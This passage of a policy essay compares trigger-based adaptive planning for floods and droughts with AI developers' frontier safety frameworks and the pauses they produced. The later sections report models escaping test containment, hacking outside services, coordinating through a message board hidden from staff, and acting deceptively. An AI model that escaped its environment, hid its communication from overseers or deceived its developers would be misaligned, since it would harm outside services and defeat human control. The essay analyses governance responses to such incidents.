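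In RAND's ranking, a version that added efficiency measures immediately, with no later reviews, came out ahead of the version that relied only on reviews. Versions that combined early action with later updates reduced the failures further. The best version also had more measures available than the updates did, including faster water recycling, so timing doesn't fully explain its lead.

RAND included only scenarios in which rainfall declined, so the current plan's failure in 120 of the 200 doesn't mean it had a 60% chance of failing. The agency was also lucky that many local improvements cost less than the imported water they replaced. Acting early therefore saved money as well as reducing the risk, though RAND notes that moving so fast could use up staff time and community goodwill. A developer that builds a $60 million secure site gets no such saving if the attacker never comes.

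The analysts fixed the trigger and the responses in advance, and five years passed between reviews, so the test also didn't cover short-horizon iteration. It supports the value of being able to correct a plan at all, but it doesn't show whether prepared responses work better than improvised ones, or how much a program would gain by reviewing every month instead of every year.

### Why nobody can show better outcomes

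The harms that these plans are meant to prevent are rare, so it takes a very long time to see a difference between adaptive and conventional planning. Suppose 20 cities use adaptive plans and 20 similar cities use conventional ones. Each city with a conventional plan has a 1% chance of a disastrous flood each year, and adaptive planning halves that chance. Over ten years, we would expect two disasters in the conventional group and one in the adaptive group. If floods strike the cities independently, there is about a 39% chance that the adaptive group has at least as many disasters as the conventional group. We would learn very little from a decade of perfect data, even though the method halves the risk.

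Real data provide a much worse test of planning methods because nobody assigns the methods to cities at random. The places that have applied pathways most thoroughly, such as the Netherlands, New Zealand and London, had multiyear programs and money to spend. The Dutch would probably have good flood defenses under almost any planning method. A fair comparison would require knowing what the same country would have built without the method, which no one can observe.

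Many of the studies also come from people who created the methods. They have been fairly candid; RAND, for example, reported how hard its own method was to explain. The bigger risk is that the published studies leave out cases where the methods work poorly. Researchers choose problems that suit their method, and a project that a new mayor cancels may never lead to a paper.

AI developers could learn some of this faster than water planners can. A developer could randomly split its customers into two groups, each with its own filter team. One team would follow triggers and responses set at the start, while the other would decide what to do as problems arose. After six months, the developer could compare how many planted attacks got past each filter and how many ordinary requests each one blocked. It would have to keep the teams from copying each other, which would be a problem if one of them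 found a dangerous loophole.

A foundation could run a slower version by asking a random half of its new grantees to write down what evidence would make them change their plans, then checking after a year which half had responded more quickly to changes in the threat. Neither experiment would provide much evidence about secure sites. A developer may build only one or two of them, and if the defenses hold, the developer may never find out whether anyone seriously tried to get in.

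## What happened when water plans reached their triggers

We can check whether officials followed their plans when conditions changed, though nobody can compare the floods that cities would have suffered under different planning methods. London, the Netherlands, the Colorado River basin and Sydney have each used signposts for more than ten years. These are famous cases rather than a representative sample, and not all of the plans were developed with DMDU methods. A numerical trigger has started its intended measure only in the Colorado basin and Sydney.

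### London

Thames Estuary 2100 is a plan to protect London and the Thames estuary from tidal flooding until the end of the century. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, wrote it with local partners, and the government approved it in 2012. The plan is based on an assumed sea-level rise of 90 centimeters by 2100, but the agency can adapt it to a rise of up to 2.7 meters. The Thames Barrier is a row of movable gates across the river in east London that closes against storm tides. Walls upstream hold back smaller tides, so the gates can stay open most of the time.

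The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, wall condition, Barrier closures and the number of people at risk. It reviews them every five years and updates the whole plan every ten. The clearest tipping point is an average of 50 closures a year. Beyond that, engineers could not maintain the gates properly and the Barrier might become less reliable, according to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. Higher walls upstream would let the agency leave the gates open on more high tides. The plan fixes how far each wall must rise in each phase, and the reviews normally change only the dates.

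The first scare came in the year to mid-2014, when the Barrier closed 50 times, more than twice the previous record of 24. Carbon Brief's *Thames Barrier's extraordinary year prompts government to reconsider long-term flood plans* called this the first breach of the limit and reported that London's mayor, Boris Johnson, wondered whether the plans were adequate. But the limit applies to a long-run average, and the agency attributed the extra closures to unusually high river flows after record rain. Its five-year review in 2016, summarized in the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), found no trend in closures, storm surges or peak river flows and left every date unchanged. That looks right in hindsight, because the Barrier closed no more than ten times in any of the next six years.

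The 2016 review also had gaps. The agency had no data on waves, could not accurately measure the area of mudflats and saltmarsh, and had no results for land-use planning. For public attitudes, it relied mainly on a national survey. In each case it left the plan unchanged. None of these gaps was critical to the flood defenses, but planners can easily start to treat missing data as reassuring.

The Environment Agency's ten-year monitoring review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), found that the sea at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, rose by about 1.4 millimeters a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimeters a year between 1990 and 2018. Closures still showed no statistically significant increase. The share of walls in the required condition had fallen from 98.6% to 97.5% in five years, just below the 98% target, which suggested that they were wearing out faster than expected.

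The agency then revised the plan in 2023. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* gives these changes:

| Task | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise walls downstream of the Barrier | By 2040, with 5 years of planning | By 2040, with 10 to 15 years of planning |
| Raise walls upstream of the Barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Decide what should replace or upgrade the Barrier | By 2050 | By 2040 |
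| Have that option working | By 2070 | By 2070 |

The upstream date moved because the agency now expects annual closures to reach 50 sooner. It worked with the University of Southampton to build a model that simulates many futures and combines sea-level rise with storm surges, tidal cycles and forecasting errors. Brand and Haigh, in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, attribute the 15-year change to updated climate data and the peaks of multi-year tidal cycles.

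Caution also played a part. The agency switched to the highest sea-level scenario in the 2018 national projections, a rise of 1.15 meters between 1990 and 2100, and raised its estimate of present-day spring tides. The Environment Agency's May 2023 press release, *Thames Estuary 2100*, attributes the earlier milestones to accelerating sea-level rise, but that is only part of the explanation, because the monitoring review had found that the measured rate was similar to the one the original plan assumed. London's extra warning came from a model and the decision to plan for a worse future, and a trigger tied to observed closures would not have gone off.

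The other two changes came mainly from longer lead times, not from the sea. The Barrier's successor still has to work by 2070, but the agency now allows 30 years instead of 20 between the decision and that date. Downstream, the deadline stayed at 2040, but planning now has to begin between 2025 and 2030 instead of in 2035. A developer with a half-prepared secure site could likewise find that the remaining work will take longer than planned if it checked its builders' schedule as often as its threat reports.

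The Environment Agency carried out the first phase of the plan. Its *Thames Estuary Asset Management (TEAM) 2100 programme* describes ten years of repairs and replacements, worth more than £450 million, that ended in March 2025 and better protected over 34,000 homes. This is the agency's own account, and London would have needed most of that work under any plan. The expensive steps come later, and the agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost from 2023 to 2100 at around £16.2 billion, about 50% more than the 2012 estimate, partly because of inflation and faster wear.

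The agency cannot take those steps alone, since it maintains only 12% of the fixed defenses, or 39% by length. Along most of the London riverside, an 1879 act lets it repair neglected walls and charge their owners. Elsewhere it has no express power to make owners do the work. The TE2100 Advisory Group, a panel of outside experts and officials, therefore wrote to Thérèse Coffey, then environment secretary, asking for a long-term funding solution and for the plan to have statutory force in spatial planning. It also wanted the government to review how owners maintain and pay for the other 88% of the defenses.

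The monitoring has continued. The Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary (outcomes)* scheduled the next check of the indicators for 2025, along with an investment strategy. The agency added a summary of the 15-year monitoring review to its online collection of plan documents, *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023), on August 6, 2026. The delay between the scheduled check and the summary hardly matters for walls due in 2050, but a delay that long would make the readings useless for a threat that changes in months.

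### The Netherlands

The Dutch Delta Programme has what London's advisers asked for. The Delta Act, in force since 2012, requires the government to send parliament an updated program every year with the national budget. It also created a commissioner to coordinate the work and a Delta Fund, which spends more than €1 billion a year. In 2014 the program settled national strategies for flood safety, fresh water and building in low-lying areas. Legal standards followed in 2017, with the goal that by 2050 nobody living behind a main dike should face more than a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood.

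The program relies less on fixed trigger values than the law might suggest. A signal group of experts from research institutes and government bodies watches for developments that could require a change of plan, such as new findings on sea level or river flows, and reports them to the commissioner. Officials reassess all the strategies every six years.

The biggest signal so far came around 2016, when new research suggested that the Antarctic ice sheet might break up much faster than scientists had assumed. This could make the measures planned for the late 21st century necessary decades earlier. The Delta Programme ordered extra research in response, which grew into a national program on sea-level rise that began in 2019. The first six-year reassessment, in 2020, kept the main strategies and adjusted the details.

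Dutch tide gauges took much longer to show a change. In 2018 the country's regular sea-level report still found no acceleration along the coast. The 2022 edition found that the rise had increased from about 1.8 to about 2.9 millimeters a year, starting around 1993. Analysts therefore needed almost three decades of data to confirm a 60% increase in the rate. A program that waited for its local gauges to show the acceleration would have started its research well after the signal group did.

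Whether research was enough depends on what else happened in the meantime. The Dutch were already strengthening dikes to meet the 2050 standards, and another few years of study cost little compared with a new storm barrier. But towns kept growing, and in 2021 the Delta Commissioner warned that most of the new homes planned for the next decade were in places prone to flooding, waterlogging or subsidence. Each new neighborhood next to a dike makes the dike harder to widen later, so some options can disappear while the research continues.

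The next set of national climate scenarios, in 2023, put the upper estimate of sea-level rise by 2100 at about 1.2 meters and did not rule out 2.5 meters if the ice breaks up quickly. The second six-year reassessment, scheduled for 2026, therefore had to start from a wider range than the first. So far no signpost has required the program to make a very expensive decision. The government has kept monitoring conditions and funding the program for more than a decade, longer than for most adaptive plans.

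### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people in seven US states and Mexico. A 1922 compact and a later treaty entitle the states and Mexico to 16.5 million acre-feet a year (one acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic meters). Since 2000 the river has carried about 12.4 million a year. Two large reservoirs, Lake Powell upstream and Lake Mead downstream, covered the difference for years because they were nearly full when the drought began.

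In 2007, the federal government and the states agreed on rules for sharing shortages through 2026. Lake Mead's surface level is the signpost. Every August, the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, forecasts the level for the following January 1, and the forecast determines how much less water Arizona and Nevada receive.

| Forecast level of Lake Mead | Cut under the 2007 rules, acre-feet a year |
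|---|---|
| At or below 1,075 feet | 333,000 |
| Below 1,050 feet | 417,000 |
| Below 1,025 feet | 500,000 |

California, which has older rights, took no cuts under these rules. Mexico agreed to its own reductions separately.

The Bureau used RDM only after the triggers were in place. For its 2012 Basin Study, it worked with RAND to test the river system in thousands of simulated futures. The study's median projection was a shortfall of 3.2 million acre-feet a year by 2060. Using scenario discovery, the study found that the upper states would probably fail to deliver the water they owe downstream if the river's long-term average flow fell below about 13.8 million acre-feet and the driest eight years averaged less than 11.2 million. The flow since 2000 has been low enough to meet the first condition if it persists. The study compared sets of remedies, from conservation to desalination, but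 did not commit anyone to them.

Lake Mead dipped below 1,075 feet in the summers of 2015 and 2016 without triggering an official shortage, because the rules count only the lake level forecast for January 1. Water users also left some of their supply in the lake, partly to stay above the trigger. In 2019 the states added a drought plan with further cuts starting at 1,090 feet. The plan included cuts for California for the first time, but only at much lower lake levels.

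On August 16, 2021, the Bureau of Reclamation forecast that Lake Mead would fall to about 1,066 feet and declared the first shortage in the Colorado River's history. The cuts took effect in January 2022. The 2007 rules and the 2019 plan together cut Arizona's supply by 512,000 acre-feet, about 18% of its yearly share, and many farmers in the center of the state lost most of their river water. They had known the trigger level for 14 years, so nobody had to argue about whether the drought was bad enough to justify cuts.

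The cuts were much too small to stop the decline. Even in a year of normal releases from Lake Powell, users and evaporation took about 1.2 million acre-feet more from Lake Mead than flowed in. The smallest cut in the 2007 rules covered 28% of this gap and the largest 42%. The trigger also came late, when the lake was only about a third full. In June 2022, with levels still falling, the head of the Bureau told the states to save another 2 to 4 million acre-feet the next year, four to eight times the largest cut in the 2007 rules.

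The states missed the Bureau's deadline for agreeing on how to do it. In May 2023, after an unusually snowy winter had eased the pressure, Arizona, California and Nevada offered to save 3 million acre-feet by the end of 2026. The federal government was to pay about $1.2 billion for 2.3 million of that.

The triggers worked as written, but the negotiators had set them too weakly. Part of the reason was technical, as the 2007 analysis relied mainly on flows from the previous hundred years, most of them wetter than what followed. The larger reason was probably political, since the states that would bear the cuts had to agree to them. The negotiators did call their rules interim, and the rules gave users a reason to conserve early by letting them bank saved water in the lake. But a trigger can be accurate, public and legally binding and still start a measure that achieves less than half of what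 is needed. Planners should therefore also calculate what happens to the reservoir, or to the model weights, if the prepared response goes exactly to plan.

The seven states have found it harder to agree on rules to replace those of 2007. They missed federal deadlines for a joint proposal in November 2025 and February 2026. In January 2026, the Bureau published a draft with several alternatives, which it had tested with DMDU methods against a wide range of future flows. Those tests can show how low the lakes would fall under each alternative, but not whether Arizona or Colorado should use less water.

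### Sydney

The government of New South Wales set a clear trigger for building a desalination plant in Sydney but did not wait for it. During a long drought in the 2000s, the government announced that it would build the plant, then changed its mind. Under its 2006 water plan, it would prepare the site, design and contracts, but start construction only if the city's dams fell to about 30% of capacity. Advisers had worked out that a prepared plant could be ready before the remaining water ran out. A developer that has finished stage one of a secure site has the same kind of option.

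The signpost was easy to check because Sydney publishes its dam levels every week. By February 2007 the dams were down to about 34%, which was still above the trigger. With a state election due the next month, the government announced that it would build the plant anyway.

Heavy storms arrived in June, and the dams were more than half full when the government signed the main contract in July. The plant cost about A$1.9 billion, delivered its first water in January 2010, and could supply about 15% of the city's demand. By mid-2012 the dams were almost full and the operator shut the plant down. Keeping it on standby cost water customers roughly A$500,000 a day.

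The February decision is easier to defend than the July one. If the dams had kept falling by one percentage point a month, they would have reached 30% in June, so the government gained perhaps four months of lead time in a drought that nobody knew how to forecast. Waiting too long and running out of water would have been a far worse mistake than building too early. By July, however, dam levels had risen a long way and the government had not yet signed the contract. It could have kept the finished design and waited. Instead, it went ahead because it had promised to, as if the money had already been spent.

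The plant later got a second trigger, for operation. Under the rules in force in 2019, it had to restart when the dams fell below 60%. They did in January 2019, and the operator restarted the plant. It produced some water from March and reached full output around the middle of the year. The dams kept falling, to about 42% in February 2020, before heavy rain refilled them.

The plant helped during this drought, and supporters cite that as proof it was worth having. But seven months at full output yields only about 53 billion liters, or 2% of what Sydney's dams can hold. Without the plant, the dams would have fallen to a low of about 40%, still well above the 30% at which the 2006 plan would have started construction. In 2022 the state switched to running the plant flexibly all year, partly because floods and bushfires can also make dam water hard to treat. This use may prove more valuable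 than drought supply, though the plant wasn't built for it.

### Speed, warning, law and money

| Case | Speed of change | Notice | Legal force | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | Decades | 27 years from the 2023 update to the upstream deadline | Limited powers over most wall owners | £16.2 billion needed, with no settled long-term source |
| Netherlands | Decades | Decades for most measures | Delta Act and legal safety standards | Dedicated fund |
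| Colorado | Years | Over four months from declaration to cuts | Binding federal rules until 2026 | Federal payments for most of the 2023 savings |
| Sydney | Months to years | Meant to equal the construction time | Policy that ministers could drop | Water customers |

Officials departed furthest from their plans in Sydney and on the Colorado, where conditions changed fastest. Officials in London and the Netherlands have not yet had to make an unpopular decision at short notice, so their orderly record is weak evidence of how they would behave under pressure. AI programs face threats that change within months, so their position will be closer to Sydney's.

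Legal force helped on the Colorado because the rules specified the level, the date the Bureau forecasts it for, the size of the cut and who would bear it. Sydney's government could abandon its trigger with an announcement. But legal force also made the Colorado's mistake hard to correct, because the states had to negotiate every additional cut. In London, by contrast, the agency can move a deadline by 15 years on its own analysis, but it can't make most owners meet the new one. The best arrangement would probably require people to act at the trigger and let a technical body revise the trigger's value and the size of the response within agreed limits. The Dutch come closest to this, with legal standards, yearly budgets, and strategies that officials can revise every six years.

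How quickly people acted after a warning depended on money. The Dutch could pay for research out of a standing fund. On the Colorado, the largest water savings came only when the federal government offered to pay for them, almost a year after it had asked for them. If nobody has agreed in advance who will pay, negotiating that adds to the decision delay. The problem in Sydney was less obvious. Its government could pass the cost of an early start on to water customers over decades, so the people who chose caution bore little of the cost themselves.

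### How much credit the methods deserve

London provides modest evidence for adaptive pathways. In 2012 the planners favored two options for the end of the century, upgrading the existing Barrier or building a new one farther downstream at Long Reach. When the agency repeated the economic analysis for the 2023 update, the options' costs and benefits had moved much closer together, so it kept every option open, including a barrier at Tilbury. If it had committed to one of the two favorites in 2012, it would have lost that choice. A major deadline also changed by 15 years without anyone having to redesign the plan.

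A competent agency with a conventional plan might have done the same, since it would have received the same climate projections and governments routinely revise ordinary infrastructure plans. The pathways method most likely added a schedule of reviews, a list of things to measure, and a stated limit of 50 closures, which gave the modelers a specific question to answer. The Barrier had already been protecting London from flooding since the 1980s, so the method can't be credited with that protection.

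The Dutch Delta Act may have resulted more from the disastrous flood of 1953 than from any planning method. A funder that copied the signal group but not the fund would leave out the more expensive part.

The Colorado River states agreed on their triggers five years before the Basin Study, so RDM can't be credited with the triggers or blamed for their weakness. The study described the danger well, and the Bureau used related methods when it drafted rules for the period after 2026. But the 2019 drought plan came seven years after the study, and falling reservoirs probably did more than the simulations to bring it about.

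Sydney's 2006 plan is the closest of the four to a test of option reasoning, but the government abandoned it before its result was known. If ministers had followed the rule, they would not have started construction in that drought or in the one that ended in 2020. That favors the 30% trigger, but it depended partly on the storms of June 2007. If the drought had lasted another two years, the rule might have left the city waiting for an unfinished plant, and critics would have said the government should have started in February.

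## AI safety frameworks as plans with triggers

AI developers have written their own trigger plans, called frontier safety frameworks. Each is a published policy on which safeguards apply when the developer's models reach stated capabilities. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 12 companies that have adopted one. The oldest dates from September 2023, yet developers have already faced more awkward decisions under these plans than London's planners have faced in 14 years under theirs.

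### If-then commitments

The frameworks grew out of if-then commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, describes as promises of the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place." For example, if a model could help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, its developer must have filters that reliably block such help and security that prevents theft of the model's weights. The aim was to prepare for dangers that models did not yet pose without slowing development unnecessarily early. Karnofsky (2024) added that developers would delay a model if the safeguards weren't ready.

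These promises differ from a water agency's triggers because a developer can delay its own model, whereas an agency cannot postpone a rise in the sea. Suppose the safeguards take nine months to build and tests give five months' notice that a model will need them. A developer that keeps its promise avoids any exposure by waiting four months, while one that goes ahead anyway is exposed for those four months, like any planner whose trigger came too late.

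A developer's promise to wait can therefore make up for a short warning time, but only for its own models. The promise does not restrict a rival's model with the same capability, and the rival can win customers while the developer waits.

### The frameworks part by part

An adaptive plan needs a signpost, a trigger, a prepared action, a decision-maker and a review schedule. Most AI safety frameworks include some version of each. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features the frameworks share, including conditions for halting development, testing timetables, oversight and procedures for updates.

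The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signpost | Tests and other evidence, weighed in a written risk analysis | Tests of biological, chemical, hacking and self-improvement skills | "Early warning" tests |
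| Trigger | Four thresholds: known-type and novel chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | High and Critical levels | An alert threshold, then a Critical Capability Level |
| Prepared action | Keep current protections, pursue published goals, and delay only under conditions about rivals | At High, no release without safeguards; at Critical, safeguards during development too | A response plan at the alert, and a safety review before release |
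| Decider | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | Google's internal governance bodies |
| Review | Risk report every 3 to 6 months | Rewrite under way since August 2026 | Periodic updates |

In all three frameworks, the people who decide whether a trigger has been reached work for the company that would lose money by acting on it. A committee of OpenAI's board does oversee its leadership's decisions. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must approve a risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on how risky rivals' models are. But no outsider can force either company to declare that a model has reached a trigger.

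Google DeepMind's alert threshold is the closest of the three to the early signal that Dutch and New Zealand planners use. In 2025, Google reported in its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that the model had passed the alert threshold for hacking but not the Critical Capability Level. The company said a revised model might reach that level within months, so it sped up work on safeguards.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is likely to trigger much later. It is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the overall rate of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if models normally gained the equivalent of 9 times more computing power in a year, they would have to gain 81 times more. The baseline is the fastest pace that held for at least three generations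 of models without much help from AI. By the time anyone could confidently observe such a jump, the next generation might already be in training. The policy reduces this problem by letting Anthropic act on an expected doubling, and it also suggests that earlier and more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

Anthropic also says in the policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. Its thresholds are therefore descriptions that executives interpret, whereas anyone could check whether Sydney's dams were below 30%.

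### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic used to sort its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 adds misuse filters, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, and stronger security for model weights. The company published its plans for these safeguards in October 2024, when its teams were already building them. It switched them on in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. The work therefore took at least seven months and began before Anthropic had a model that needed it.

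Anthropic's activation of AI Safety Level 3 protections for Claude Opus 4 is the best example so far, in any framework, of a trigger set in advance. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required a positive case that a model was far enough below the threshold. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but could no longer clearly rule this out. Anthropic therefore couldn't make the required case, so it activated the protections.

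A "can't rule it out" trigger produces more false alarms but misses fewer real dangers than a trigger that requires proof of danger. That was a good trade here because Anthropic found the burden of running the safeguards reasonable. The same trade would be much harder to accept at a higher level, where a false alarm could stop the company's main project for months.

On May 14, eight days before it activated the ASL-3 security standard and had to meet it, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued in its changelog that people seeking weapons are more likely to trick the model into helping than to steal it, and that few employees could steal it anyway. This is a reasonable argument about the threat, but Anthropic will struggle to persuade anyone that the timing was a coincidence.

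### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0, which dropped the commitment.

Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons. First, the capability levels it had set in advance were far more ambiguous than it expected. For biological weapons, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company probably could not meet the security requirements at higher levels without help from governments or the rest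 of the industry.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protection against state hackers, roughly RAND's SL4, moved into the second group. Anthropic now promises to delay a model in only two situations, both involving models that can automate research. In the first, it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor. In the second, it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, and its own are weaker. The company added in April that it remains free to pause in other cases.

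Anthropic changed the plan because it expected the later steps to be too burdensome to take alone. Nothing in the old policy triggered the change, and no model had forced the company to pause. Williams and Freund point out that the old promise was weaker than most people thought, since a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They still regard the change as significant. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not match them, but it now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

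### Mythos Preview and the missing trigger

Six weeks later, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release, but its policy had no threshold for hacking. Older versions had listed hacking only as a subject the company was assessing, and version 3.0 removed that listing. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have concluded that hacking was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

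The restricted release was therefore improvised, and it worked fairly well. Defenders got a head start on finding flaws. On June 9, two months after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

This case is evidence that a company can hold back without a pre-set trigger. It also shows that a list of triggers can easily miss the danger that arrives first. If Anthropic's managers had cared less about hacking, or if a competitor had been about to release a similar model, the policy would not have stopped a general release.

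### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI's framework covers hacking. By December 2025, the company was planning as though each new model could reach its High level, according to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*. A model is Critical, the top level, if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

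In July 2026, during tests with lowered safeguards, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. On August 7, OpenAI announced that a different model, Astra, had performed well enough in early tests that the company "cannot rule out" the Critical level in its safety framework. It tightened security and stopped any work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) both describe these steps as ones the framework called for.

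On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks and that its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the new monitoring and isolation would add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. Forlini also writes that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, but OpenAI's own post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, refers more cautiously to preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold.

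This pause was partly a planned response. The framework required safeguards during development at the Critical level, and OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had reached that level. But the same post gives the Hugging Face incident as a reason for urgency, and nobody outside the company can tell whether Astra's test results alone would have led to a pause.

The incident also exposed a problem with where OpenAI had set its trigger. Until Astra, OpenAI had rated every model High or lower, so the models that hacked five organizations were below the level at which its framework requires safeguards during development. A capability threshold can be sensible for the harm it was meant to prevent, here a huge attack by an exceptionally skilled model, and still miss a smaller attack by a poorly contained model.

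OpenAI then adopted a much better trigger. Its monitoring tools must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the training run or test. The rule specifies what to watch, how long people have and what happens if they can't resolve the alert. It can't help with activity the tools miss. According to Forlini, the agents in the July incident had worked together for months by leaving notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know about.

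### OpenAI's second pause and its November rules

The next test came within five weeks, on September 20, when an internal OpenAI research model got limited internet access from a restricted training environment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the model had found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

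An incident triggered this pause, not a capability threshold. The August rule covered only the individual run in which an alert occurred, but OpenAI stopped work on all of its most capable models for 11 days. None of its published rules had specified how far a pause should extend or when it should end. The response was largely improvised but quick, and the company had practiced pausing the month before.

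While the pause was still on, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a different kind of rule, which would require developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any large reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, detailed arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already require them. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and accepts that AI developers cannot yet make them as rigorous as those industries do.

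In November OpenAI put some of this into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. Protections differ at each stage, and a model must pass a review before it moves to the next. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

OpenAI wrote these rules in response to the summer's incidents, but they are set in advance for future models. They also avoid a common weakness of triggers such as capability thresholds, which work only if somebody notices that a model has crossed them. These rules apply when the company is about to give a model to its staff, which it can hardly fail to notice. They still depend on the quality of the review. If the reviewers almost always approve, the review will delay the model by a few days without protecting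 anyone.

### Anthropic's training delay

In August, Anthropic saw no need to follow OpenAI. It argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay after all in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

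Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and Anthropic did not claim a threshold in its policy had been reached. The company chose to delay, which its policy allows but does not require.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. The small effect isn't surprising, since Anthropic's smaller experiments and its competitors' work continue.

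The estimate is a strong argument against treating the delay as a way to slow the threat. The delay may still be worthwhile, because it gives Anthropic's engineers six weeks to prepare protections for a model before it exists. If they use the time well, the company could avoid leaving its own most capable model exposed for up to six weeks. The value of the 14-day wait is harder to assess. Testers could find a serious flaw before researchers rely on the model, but two weeks is much less time than AISI needed to build one hard test.

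### Learning, or giving way?

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in less than three years, five of them between February and July 2026. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in the same month that one of its models approached the framework's top level. Frequent revision could mean that companies are learning, or that they drop promises that become hard to keep.

The case for learning starts with how little anyone knew in 2023. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that companies should publish risk policies early and improve them through use, as they do with products. Several of Anthropic's changes fit this description:

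- It stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a reason for stricter safeguards, because at the level it had first chosen, this did not seem to justify ASL-3. Reaching that level now leads to more tests and faster preparation, so a trigger became a signal.
- It extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, after finding that the shorter interval led teams to test often instead of testing well.
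- It dropped a fixed safety margin between current models and the thresholds, because nobody could measure the margin reliably.

Each of these changes corrected a mistake, though some had drawbacks. Six months between evaluations is a long time when models improve as fast as they did in 2026.

Whether Anthropic weakened its commitments under pressure depends on which ones changed and when. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach its next threshold for AI research, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. But it admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one. The change mattered less than it might seem, because crossing the old threshold would have required a written case about misalignment risks, not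 a pause, and Anthropic had already published a report on sabotage risks for the model. Still, raising a threshold just as a model approaches it deserves some suspicion.

The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that developers should pause now, based on what people would have promised in 2020. Had people written if-then commitments then, they might well have agreed to pause if an AI system behaved deceptively or pretended to share its makers' goals. Models have since done both, or come close. The argument has some force, because people get used to warning signs that arrive gradually. But commitments from 2020 would also have contained many bad guesses, as Anthropic's promise about self-copying did, and developers have no good reason to be bound by those.

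It is better to judge a revision by the reason for it. Changing a rule counts as learning if new evidence shows that a danger is smaller or that a test doesn't work, but it weakens the commitment if the danger is the same and only the disadvantages of acting have grown. By this standard, most of the technical changes before 2026 count as learning. Dropping the pause mostly does not, because Anthropic itself explains it by what competitors might do.

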